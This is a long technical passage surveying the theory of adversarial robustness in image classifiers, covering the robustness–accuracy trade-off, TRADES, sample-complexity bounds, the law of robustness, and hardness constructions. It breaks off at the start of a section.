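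The inequality can be applied without assuming anything about photographs. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each of the 3,072 values in a single photograph produces noisy copies that follow a Gaussian distribution by construction. If a network misclassifies 1% of these copies, at least half of them lie within 0.23 of an error, although the noise has a length of about 5.5. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* connects adversarial examples with ordinary errors in this way. A network that makes mistakes under random noise cannot be robust to much smaller, deliberately chosen changes around those noisy images, however localized the original photographs are.

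## The trade-off between robustness and accuracy

In the geometric theorems, a classifier with fewer errors has more room to be robust. On some tasks the two goals conflict, and the most accurate classifiers are the easiest to attack. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a simple task of this kind and offered it as an explanation for the accuracy that networks lose in adversarial training. (Standard accuracy and robust accuracy are 100% minus the corresponding errors.)

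### A task where the goals conflict

The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small.

Suppose $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. A single weak feature has the same sign as the label 51.2% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so a classifier that predicts the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by up to $2\eta$, or 0.06, can subtract $0.06y$ from each weak feature. The average then has mean $-0.03y$, and the same classifier is right 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses only $x_1$ is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't change the sign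 of $x_1$, which is either 1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier gets the best of both. If its standard accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then against changes of $2\eta$ in every coordinate its robust accuracy is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p=0.95$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is 19%. A classifier with 96% standard accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy. At 95% standard accuracy, the limit is 95%, which the classifier that uses only $x_1$ attains. Each additional point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the limit by 19 points.

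The proof compares attacked inputs with ordinary ones. On 5% of ordinary inputs, $x_1$ points to the wrong label and the weak features point to the right one. A classifier that errs on 1% of all inputs can err on at most a fifth of these, so it has to follow the weak features on at least four fifths of them. After the attack, $x_1$ points to the true label and the weak features point to the wrong one on 95% of inputs. Each of these looks exactly like an ordinary input that has the opposite label and a misleading $x_1$, so the classifier follows the weak features just as often and is right on at most a fifth of them, or 19% of all inputs.

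To cover the remaining 5%, let $e_1$ be the classifier's error rate on ordinary inputs where $x_1$ is right and $e_2$ its error rate where $x_1$ is wrong. The classifier's standard error is $pe_1+(1-p)e_2$. The attack makes each input look like an ordinary one with the opposite label, so the classifier is right under attack only when it would misclassify that ordinary input. Its accuracy under attack is therefore $(1-p)e_1+pe_2$, which for $p\ge\tfrac12$ is at most $p/(1-p)$ times the standard error.

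The limit is information-theoretic, and more data would not remove it. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that the training method matters when the weak features are slightly stronger ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt d$). Ordinary training of a linear classifier then gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives a classifier that uses only $x_1$.

They found a similar pattern in real data. In linear classifiers that told handwritten fives from sevens, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. On CIFAR-10, a network with ordinary training had a standard accuracy of 92.2%. Adversarial training reduced this to 89.6% with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, to 86.5% with 4/255 and to 79.6% with 8/255.

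According to *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), the attack in the theoretical task does not produce adversarial examples as the paper defines them. The attack makes the weak features look like those of the other class, and in the numerical example, a typical attacked input is at least three million times more likely to occur with the other label than with its own. The panda picture, by contrast, still looks like a panda after the attack. The theorem fits tasks where the features are only evidence of the label. For example, a fraudulent payment remains fraudulent no matter how many details the fraudster changes to make it look normal.

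### How TRADES balances the two errors

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from a simple identity. Under the constant-prediction definition, an attacker wins on an input either because the classifier already gets it wrong or because the classifier gets it right but the decision boundary lies within the radius. So

$$\text{robust error}=\text{standard error}+\text{boundary error},$$

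where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can push across the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues illustrated the trade-off between standard error and boundary error by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ with alternating negative and positive labels. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no standard error, but its boundary error is 100% because every point is within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a standard error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is half that of the perfectly accurate classifier.

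Gradient training cannot minimise these errors directly, because each input counts as either 0 or 1 and a small change in the parameters usually changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues replaced both terms with smooth upper bounds. Their method, TRADES, looks for parameters that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(g_\theta(X),Y\big)+w\max_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(X),\,g_\theta(X+z)\big)\Big],$$

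where $g_\theta(x)$ is the network's output for $x$ and $w$ is a weight that the trainer chooses. The first term is the ordinary loss on unaltered inputs. The second compares the network's output for an altered input with its output for the original, which pushes the decision boundary away from the data. It does not use the label $Y$, so a trainer can also compute it on unlabelled pictures. Madry and colleagues' min-max objective has only one term, so it has no setting that favours one kind of error over the other.

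Increasing the weight $w$ raises robust accuracy and lowers standard accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255), a small network had 91.3% standard accuracy and 26.5% robust accuracy with $w=0.1$, 87.0% and 44.7% with $w=1$, and 81.7% and 50.6% with $w=5$. On MNIST with a radius of 0.1, increasing $w$ over the same range raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. With a larger network and $w=6$, TRADES reached 84.9% standard accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for Madry and colleagues' method.

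Both terms in the identity can be zero if the classes are far enough apart, which depends on the data. So neither the identity nor these measurements show that the conflict is unavoidable.

### Are the classes in real images far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from every training image in four datasets to the nearest training image of a different class. On CIFAR-10, the smallest of these distances was 0.212, about seven times the usual attack radius of 0.031. On MNIST it was 0.737, against a radius of 0.1. Two of the datasets, house numbers (SVHN) and a subset of ImageNet, contained a few duplicate images with conflicting labels and a few very noisy images. Without three such images, the smallest distance in SVHN was 0.094, about three times the attack radius of 0.031. Test images were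 similarly far from training images of other classes.

If every two classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust to changes smaller than $r$ by giving each input the label of the closest class. After such a change, an input is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other, so its label stays the same. For CIFAR-10, the measured separation gives $r = 0.106$. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in such data. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because its two classes follow bell curves, which have no outer limit and therefore overlap.

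The classifier in this argument uses every possible member of each class, whereas a learner has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not prove perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. They expect close pairs to be rare because they found none in the test sets.

But when there are many dimensions, a large distance between sampled points is weak evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible. In a sample of 60,000 inputs from the task with 10,000 weak features, the closest two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some coordinate. That is over 60 times the attack radius of 0.06, so the sample would pass the separation test, even though accuracy and robustness provably conflict on that task. Bubeck and colleagues observe that people classify photographs robustly, which is a stronger reason to think photographs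 are different from that task.

### How much of the loss comes from limited data?

Yang and colleagues suggest that poor generalisation explains why training doesn't find an accurate and robust classifier, if one exists. A network that generalises poorly does much better on its training pictures than on new ones. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of unaltered training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of unaltered test pictures. Under attack, the figures were about 93% and 43.5%. Dropout, a standard remedy, randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Adding it to TRADES at $w=6$ raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and left standard accuracy almost unchanged.

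Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed how extra training data can increase error even when every label is right. Suppose the true rule is $y=x_1+x_3$, and the learner picks the smallest weights (by Euclidean length) that fit its examples exactly. From the single example (0, 0, 1) with label 1, it learns the weights (0, 0, 1), which are wrong only on $x_1$. If it also gets the example (1, 1, 0) with label 1, it learns (½, ½, 1), because splitting the weight equally between the first two coordinates minimizes the length. This halves the error in the weight on $x_1$ but adds an error in the weight on $x_2$. If the coordinates are independent with mean zero, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

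The altered pictures in adversarial training are also extra examples and may distort a network in a similar way. In the linear problem, enough varied examples force the weights to be right, and the harm disappears. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training reduced standard accuracy less as they used more labelled pictures.

By contrast, Tsipras and colleagues found in their experiments that adversarial training improved standard accuracy when there were very few examples, most clearly on MNIST, and began to reduce it as the training set grew. Both observations could be right. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Min and colleagues in which, for small perturbations, the gap first widens with more data and then closes.

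Unlabelled pictures can supply some of the missing data. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels a large set of new pictures, then a second network trains robustly on both the old and the new ones. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, this method reduces robust error to the level of standard error without raising standard error above that of ordinary training. An earlier paper, *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), reports that self-training removed most of the gap in a simple problem, fitting a staircase-shaped function.

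On CIFAR-10, self-training with 500,000 unlabelled pictures removed part of the gap. It raised the standard accuracy of adversarial training from 87.3% to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary network self-trained on the same pictures reached 96.4% standard accuracy, so the robust network was still 4.6 points behind. The trade-off also depends on the type of change the network must withstand. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations and shifts of the picture, standard accuracy rose slightly, from 94.6% to 95.0%, even without the extra data.

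Limited data therefore explains part of the loss, but these experiments don't show that it explains all of it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, which in some tasks takes far more training data than ordinary learning.

### The gap on standard benchmarks

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The robust models come from RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests every entry with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack. The table shows the most robust model in each category.

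| Pictures and attack radius | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard accuracy of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best ordinary models often have better designs. Bunzel also compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of standard accuracy of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ radius and 8.5 points on ImageNet. With the $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, the most robust CIFAR-10 model was slightly more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, though the two designs were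 not identical.

The best evidence against a fixed trade-off is that standard and robust accuracy have risen together. Madry and colleagues' network had 87.3% standard accuracy and 47.0% robust accuracy at almost the same radius, under a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Much of the progress since then came from larger networks and from training on millions of images made by diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) also trained classifiers to match the diffusion model's internal representation of each image, which improved both accuracies on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They still used the TRADES loss for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

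### A predicted ceiling of 90%

Could larger networks and more data close the rest of the gap? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures. For very good artificial pictures, their results fitted a formula of the form

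$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures and the other letters are constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains. Bartoldson and colleagues converted the loss into accuracy and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality.

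They used the formula to choose an efficient combination of network size and data, and reached a robust accuracy of 73.7%, about three points above the previous record. Training that model took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Matching the robust accuracy they estimated for people would take roughly $10^{30}$ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

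The estimate for people came from a small experiment in which three members of the research team classified the 2,629 altered test pictures that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would classify the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 pictures "invalid", meaning that they no longer clearly showed the object named by their label. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.5% and the estimate for people 96.5%.

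The match between the two figures of about 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The formula extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude of computation, and the human figure comes from three people who knew what the study was about. The attack was also designed to fool the network. An attack that found the worst change for a human viewer would presumably fool people more often, so 90.5% is not an estimate of people's own robust accuracy.

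The invalid pictures still weaken the argument from separation. No two CIFAR-10 training photographs from different classes are closer than 0.212, but changes of about 0.031 made 7% of the test pictures unrecognisable or made them look like something else. Some photographs of deer are evidently much closer to images that people would label "cat" than to the nearest photograph of a cat. The constant-prediction definition counts a classifier as wrong when it agrees with people about such an image, so some of the robust error measured at this radius comes from the definition.

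No model has yet come close enough to the ceiling to test it. The 75.3% in Bunzel's comparison is less than two points above Bartoldson and colleagues' result, and the newest model in that comparison dates from 2024. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) still described the 2024 result as the state of the art on CIFAR-10. The trend also may not hold for other kinds of model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites findings that larger ImageNet classifiers are generally more robust, but larger language models are not consistently so.

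*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust classifiers divide pictures into classes as people do. The study used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched people's choices about 50% of the time, while the majority choice of other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. Exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches any given choice, so the classifiers' average has to be 50%. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

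The better test used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training keeps a classifier's answers stable within a small radius of its training photographs, but further away the classifier's class boundaries can still differ from people's.

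## How much data and how large a model robustness requires

Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training images but not on new ones, which suggests that they need more data. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a simple task in which robust learning provably takes more examples than ordinary learning.

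### A task where one example is not enough

Each input $x$ has $d$ coordinates and a label $y$ of +1 or −1. The coordinates are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the mean of $x$ is $y\theta$, where $\theta$ is a vector of length $\sqrt d$ that the learner does not know. If $\sigma$ is at most a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, one example $(x,y)$ is enough for ordinary learning. The learner predicts the sign of a weighted sum of a new input's coordinates, using the entries of $yx$ as the weights. With high probability, this classifier's error on unperturbed inputs is at most 1%.

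Suppose $d$ is 1,000,000, every coordinate of $\theta$ is +1 or −1, and $\sigma=19$. On new positive inputs, the weighted sum averages 1 million with a standard deviation of 0.36 million, so the classifier gets about 0.3% of them wrong. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.25 can lower the sum by 3.8 million by pushing every coordinate against its weight, and the classifier then gets practically every input wrong. This is possible because each weight is a coordinate of $\theta$ plus noise about 19 times as large. The noise mostly cancels out on ordinary inputs, but the attacker can make all of it count in one direction. Averaging 23 examples instead of using just one reduces the noise enough to bring the robust error below 1%. A classifier that used $\theta$ itself as weights would have almost no robust error, so the one-example classifier fails for lack of data.

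The averaging method needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples when the $\ell_\infty$ radius $\varepsilon$ is at most ¼ (and not so tiny that one example is enough). Schmidt and colleagues proved that no method can do much better, because every learner has a robust error of nearly 50% with fewer than about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples. In the proof, they draw $\theta$ at random. After a few noisy examples, the best estimate $\hat\theta$ is close to zero in every coordinate. Given the examples, new positive inputs are spread around $\hat\theta$ and new negative ones around $-\hat\theta$. If no coordinate of $\hat\theta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, an attacker who doesn't know which classifier the learner chose can still subtract $\hat\theta$ from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones, so that the learner cannot tell the two classes apart.

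The gap depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all exactly +1 or −1, each matching the pattern of its class slightly more often than not. Rounding every coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robust learning too. A linear classifier cannot round, so the number of examples it needs again grows roughly as $\sqrt d$. The digits in MNIST are almost purely black and white, and adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training examples a network needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, the layer made no significant difference.

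### How large can the gap be?

Bubeck and colleagues' theorem limits how much extra data robustness can require, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates on the list $\mathcal F$.

The proof is shortest when some classifier on the list has no robust error. The learner keeps any candidate that no attack can fool on the training examples. A candidate with robust error above $\delta$ passes this test on $n$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\delta)^n\le e^{-\delta n}$. The chance that any bad candidate passes is therefore at most $|\mathcal F|e^{-\delta n}$, which is below one third once

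$$n\ \ge\ \frac1\delta\,\ln\big(3|\mathcal F|\big).$$

If even the best candidate has some robust error, the learner has to compare the candidates' error rates. For all candidates at once, the rate on the $n$ training examples differs from the true rate $p$ by at most on the order of $\sqrt{p\log|\mathcal F|/n}$. There must be enough examples to make this difference smaller than the extra error allowed.

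In the numerical example there are $2^d$ possible vectors $\theta$, so the formula gives about 69 million examples for a robust error of 1%. This is far more than the 23 that averaging needs, but the number grows only in proportion to $d$. As Bubeck and colleagues point out, the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' task can therefore be at most polynomial.

If a robust classifier exists and can be specified in a moderate number of bits, a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it. This is evidence against lack of data as the main reason classifiers are vulnerable to attacks. The argument is weaker for photographs, because nobody can list a set of classifiers known to include a robust one, and "moderate" may mean many millions. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on up to 2,000 times as many images as CIFAR-10's training set contains, without reaching full robustness. Their images were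 artificial and may teach a network less than new photographs would, but the result suggests that more data alone will not be enough.

### Why the learner may have to leave its class

For infinite classes of classifiers, learning theorists usually replace $\log|\mathcal F|$ with the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, the class of classifiers that answer "positive" to the right of some threshold on a line has VC dimension 1, because none of them can label the left of two points positive and the right one negative. In ordinary learning, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension $v$ is finite, and the learner can pick the member with the fewest errors on the training examples. Such a learner is called proper because it always outputs a member of the class, while an improper learner may output something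 else, such as a majority vote among several members.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, constructed a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, however many examples it gets. A small version has 300 points, so far apart that their neighbourhoods (where an attacker can move them) do not overlap. Each classifier in the class answers "negative" at 100 places, called its flaws, and "positive" everywhere else. Its flaws lie in the neighbourhoods of 100 different points, and no two classifiers share a flaw. Every classifier therefore gives any two flaws of the same classifier the same label, and none labels flaws of two different classifiers both negative. The class therefore cannot label any two inputs in all four ways, as a VC dimension of 2 would require.

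Now suppose that the inputs are the 200 points near which one classifier has no flaws, all equally likely and labelled positive. After 100 examples, the learner has seen at most 100 of them. A proper learner must output a classifier with 100 flaws. It can keep the flaws away from the points it has seen, but it cannot tell which of the other points are possible inputs, so on average at least 50 flaws end up near inputs, giving a robust error of at least 25%. Answering "positive" everywhere would be perfectly robust, but that classifier is not in the class. The same argument works for any number of examples if the set of points is large enough, and Montasser and colleagues combined all these cases into a single class that still has VC dimension 1.

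Adversarial training is a proper method, since it looks for the best network of a fixed design. The theorem shows that proper methods can fail even with perfect optimisation and unlimited data. But the class it uses is artificial, and nobody has shown that neural networks behave like it.

Montasser and colleagues also proved that an improper learner can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension $v$, whatever changes the attacker can make. Their learner takes a majority vote among classifiers trained on small parts of the data. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs $v\,v^*/\delta$ examples to reach robust error $\delta$. Here $v^*$ is the dual VC dimension, obtained by swapping the roles of inputs and classifiers, and it can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$. At that maximum, the bound for $v=20$ is about two million times larger than the one for ordinary learning.

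### The optimal rates

Two papers closed this exponential gap in 2026. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) proves that on the order of $v/\delta$ examples are enough when some member of the class has no robust error. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, September 2026) independently proves the same result. It also shows that when every member has some robust error, on the order of $v/\delta^2$ examples are enough to bring the learner within $\delta$ of the best member's robust error. Ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can't change anything, and it already needs this many examples in the worst case, so neither bound can be improved by more than a constant factor.

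Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner goes through every subset of its $m$ training examples. For each subset it finds a member of the class that no attack can fool on that subset, and it then lets all these classifiers vote. The proof bounds the number $q$ of "hard" examples, meaning those on which an attacker could fool the vote if the learner had left them out of the data:

1. For each hard example, fix one attacked version that fools the vote. At least half of the subsets without that example, or a quarter of all subsets, give a classifier that errs on this version.
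2. By averaging, at least one sixteenth of all subsets give a classifier that errs on $q/5$ or more of the attacked versions.
3. A class of VC dimension $v$ can produce at most about $(eq/v)^v$ different patterns of errors on $q$ points, so a large number of these subsets share one pattern.
4. A subset that contains a hard example never gives an error on its attacked version. All the subsets with the shared pattern must therefore leave out the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most $2^{m-q/5}$ subsets do that.

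Steps 3 and 4 can both hold only if $q\le 60v$. A new input is in the same position as an example the learner left out, so the expected robust error is on the order of $v/m$.

The new bounds concern the worst distribution for a given class, so they are consistent with the results for the Gaussian task. Linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions have a VC dimension of about $d$, but Schmidt and colleagues' distribution is much easier than the worst one, so both one example and $\sqrt d$ examples are below the bound.

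The bounds have little direct use for current networks. With $m = 50{,}000$ examples, $60v/m$ is below 100% only if the VC dimension $v$ is at most 833, and a network with millions of weights has a far larger VC dimension. The bounds also compare the learner only with the best member of the class, which may be easy to attack.

Part of the exponential requirement has moved from data to computation. A vote among predictors trained on roughly $v^*$ randomly chosen subsets can replace the vote among all $2^m$, but Montasser proved that some classes require about $v^*$ training runs however much data there is. This result applies to learners that can use the class only through training runs that each return the member with the least robust error on a given set of examples. In ordinary learning, three such runs are enough. The extra computation is modest for linear classifiers, where $v^*=v$, but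 each run is an exact version of adversarial training and may be intractable.

### Robust learning that no program can do

All these theorems treat a learner as a mathematical function, which need not correspond to any program. In *On the Computability of Robust PAC Learning*, Gourdeau, Lechner and Urner (2024) found a class of classifiers that such a function can learn robustly but no program can, even with unlimited running time. A program can still learn this class in the ordinary, non-robust sense.

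The construction ties the attacker's options to a logical formula. Input A is positive and occurs half of the time, B is positive and occurs a sixth of the time, and C is negative and occurs a third of the time. The attacker can always turn C into B, so no classifier can be robustly right about both. The attacker can also turn A and C into the same input, but only if the formula has a proof. If it has no proof, the best classifier labels B negative, for a robust error of one sixth. If it has a proof, no classifier can be robustly right about both A and C, so the best one accepts errors on C and labels B positive, for a robust error of one third. A learner that gets close enough to the lowest possible robust error must therefore label B according to whether the formula has a proof, which no program can decide for every formula.

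The obstacle arises because the attacker has infinitely many options. A program can check whether any single change is allowed, but it can't rule out that a proof turns up later in the list. This cannot happen with digital images, because a CIFAR-10 picture has at most $17^{3072}$ altered versions at a radius of 8/255, and a program could in principle try them all. The theorem matters mainly for attackers with an open-ended choice of inputs. Even there, Gourdeau and colleagues showed with another class that a program can sometimes learn robustly without computing robust errors.

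### The law of robustness

Robustness may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest amount by which a function's output can change per unit of Euclidean change in its input. They proved that if a function with $p$ adjustable parameters fits $n$ noisy data points in $d$ dimensions, then

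$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \text{a constant}\times\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

with high probability and up to logarithmic factors. "Fits" means that the average squared error on the training data is clearly below the noise level, so that the function has learned part of the noise.

The proof relies on concentration of measure. The inputs have a typical length of about 1 and come from a distribution such as a Gaussian, on which a function with a small Lipschitz constant $L$ is almost constant. A fixed function therefore matches random ±1 labels at all $n$ points with probability at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters of limited size can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. If $p$ is much smaller than $nd/L^2$, it is very unlikely that any of them fits all the labels.

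CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so $nd$ is about 154 million. For a network with 1.5 million parameters, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 10, and for one with 150 million it is about 1. Taken at face value, these numbers mean that the small network's output must somewhere be steep enough to change by 1 when the input moves by a tenth of its typical length, while the large network could be ten times smoother. Fitting the data at all takes only about $n$ parameters, so fitting it smoothly takes about $d$ times as many. Bubeck and Sellke also gave a matching construction with $n(d+1)$ parameters, which stores every training point and places a gentle bump of the right height on each.

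*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives an explicit version of the law with a constant factor of $\gamma/512$, where $\gamma$ is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise level. Since labels lie between −1 and 1, $\gamma$ is at most 1. Even ignoring the logarithmic factors, the proven minimum Lipschitz constant for the small network is then at most about 0.02 instead of 10. Any function that fits opposite labels at two typical inputs, which are about 1.4 apart, needs a Lipschitz constant of at least about 1.4. The law therefore describes how the required size grows but gives no useful bound for networks of these sizes.

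The law also assumes noisy labels. Without noise, a small and smooth function might fit the data perfectly. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to inputs that lack the concentration property, but photographs also seem to vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. In a comparison they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke replaced $d$ with an "effective dimension" between 15 and 150 for MNIST, which predicts that robust networks need 1 to 10 million parameters. In Madry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million.

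For ImageNet, they predicted that robustness would require 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. That prediction assumes an effective dimension on the order of a thousand. They also cite an estimate of about 40, which would lower the requirement to some 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached. The law gives a necessary size, but reaching it doesn't guarantee robustness. Bartoldson and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network had 316 million parameters, about twice $nd$, and their networks were still far from fully robust.

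### The cost of fitting noisy labels exactly

The law leaves open whether a sufficiently large model can fit noisy data exactly and still be robust. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) studies this question for regression, the task of estimating a smooth function from noisy measurements. Without an attacker, exact fitting need not slow learning, because the estimate can follow the true function almost everywhere and jump to the noisy values only in tiny regions around the training points. But an attacker can move an input into one of those regions.

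Peng and Yang proved that fitting the training data exactly adds an unavoidable term to the worst-case squared error under attack, roughly equal to the largest squared noise among the training points within the attacker's reach. This term is small as long as the attack radius is well below the distance between neighbouring training points, which is about $n^{-1/d}$ for $n$ points in $d$ dimensions. Once the radius is comparable to that distance, the error no longer shrinks as data accumulate, and at slightly larger radii it grows without limit, because more data put more noisy points within reach. In a simulation with one-dimensional inputs and a radius of 0.1, increasing the sample from 80 to 300 points raised the error under attack of one exact-fitting method from 1.23 to 2.25, while the error of a method that smooths over the noise fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

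They found a similar effect when a neural network predicted cars' fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, its ordinary error rose by 14%, while its error under attack more than doubled. This result and the law of robustness are both reasons to stop training before the network starts to fit noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping helped.

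Peng and Yang conclude that networks which nearly interpolate their training data are fundamentally incapable of robustness, but their theorem does not establish this for images. With 300 points in two dimensions, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.06, but with 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions it is 0.996, almost the full range of a pixel. Training points are far apart in so many dimensions, which is also why Bubeck and Sellke's bumps can have gentle slopes. The theorem holds the dimension fixed as the amount of data grows, and it assumes that inputs fill the cube, which photographs do not. The extra term also disappears when the labels contain no noise.

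## Tasks that are easy to learn but hard to learn robustly

Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task on which ordinary training quickly finds an accurate linear classifier. A robust classifier also exists, but statistical query (SQ) algorithms need exponentially many steps to find it. A learner that tries every candidate classifier could find it from few examples, but would also take exponential time.

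### Two classes that look like noise

The construction starts with two distributions over single numbers. In a small version, the first takes the values 1 and −1 with probability ½ each. The second takes the value 0 with probability ⅔, and √3 and −√3 with probability ⅙ each. Both have mean 0, mean square 1 and mean cube 0, like a standard bell curve, so we can't distinguish them by the averages of $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$. But every value of one distribution is at least 0.73 away from every value of the other. The lowest power whose mean differs is the fourth, with a mean of 1 for the first distribution and 3 for the second.

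A distribution's moments are the averages of the powers of its values, and a distribution with more points can match more moments of the bell curve. For any $m$, Bubeck and colleagues construct one distribution on $m$ points and another on $m+1$, both of which match the bell curve's first $m$ moments. The two sets of points are at least about $1/\sqrt m$ apart. The researchers then add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $1/m$ to each value, which gives both distributions smooth densities and keeps their first $m$ moments matched.

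Each input has $d$ coordinates, and the task has $k$ secret directions at right angles to one another. Along each secret direction, an input from class A follows the first distribution and an input from class B follows the second. In every other direction, both classes are ordinary Gaussian noise.

Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify robustly by measuring the input along each one and choosing the class whose set of points lies near at least 90% of the values. Turning a typical member of class A into a typical member of class B requires changing at least 80% of these values by about $1/\sqrt m$ each, which is a total Euclidean distance on the order of $\sqrt{k/m}$.

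One further coordinate is 0 in class A and a small number $\rho$ in class B, so a linear classifier that thresholds this coordinate at $\rho/2$ never errs on unaltered inputs. An attacker who can shift inputs by more than $\rho$ can erase this difference, and then only the secret directions distinguish the classes.

### Why averages do not reveal the directions

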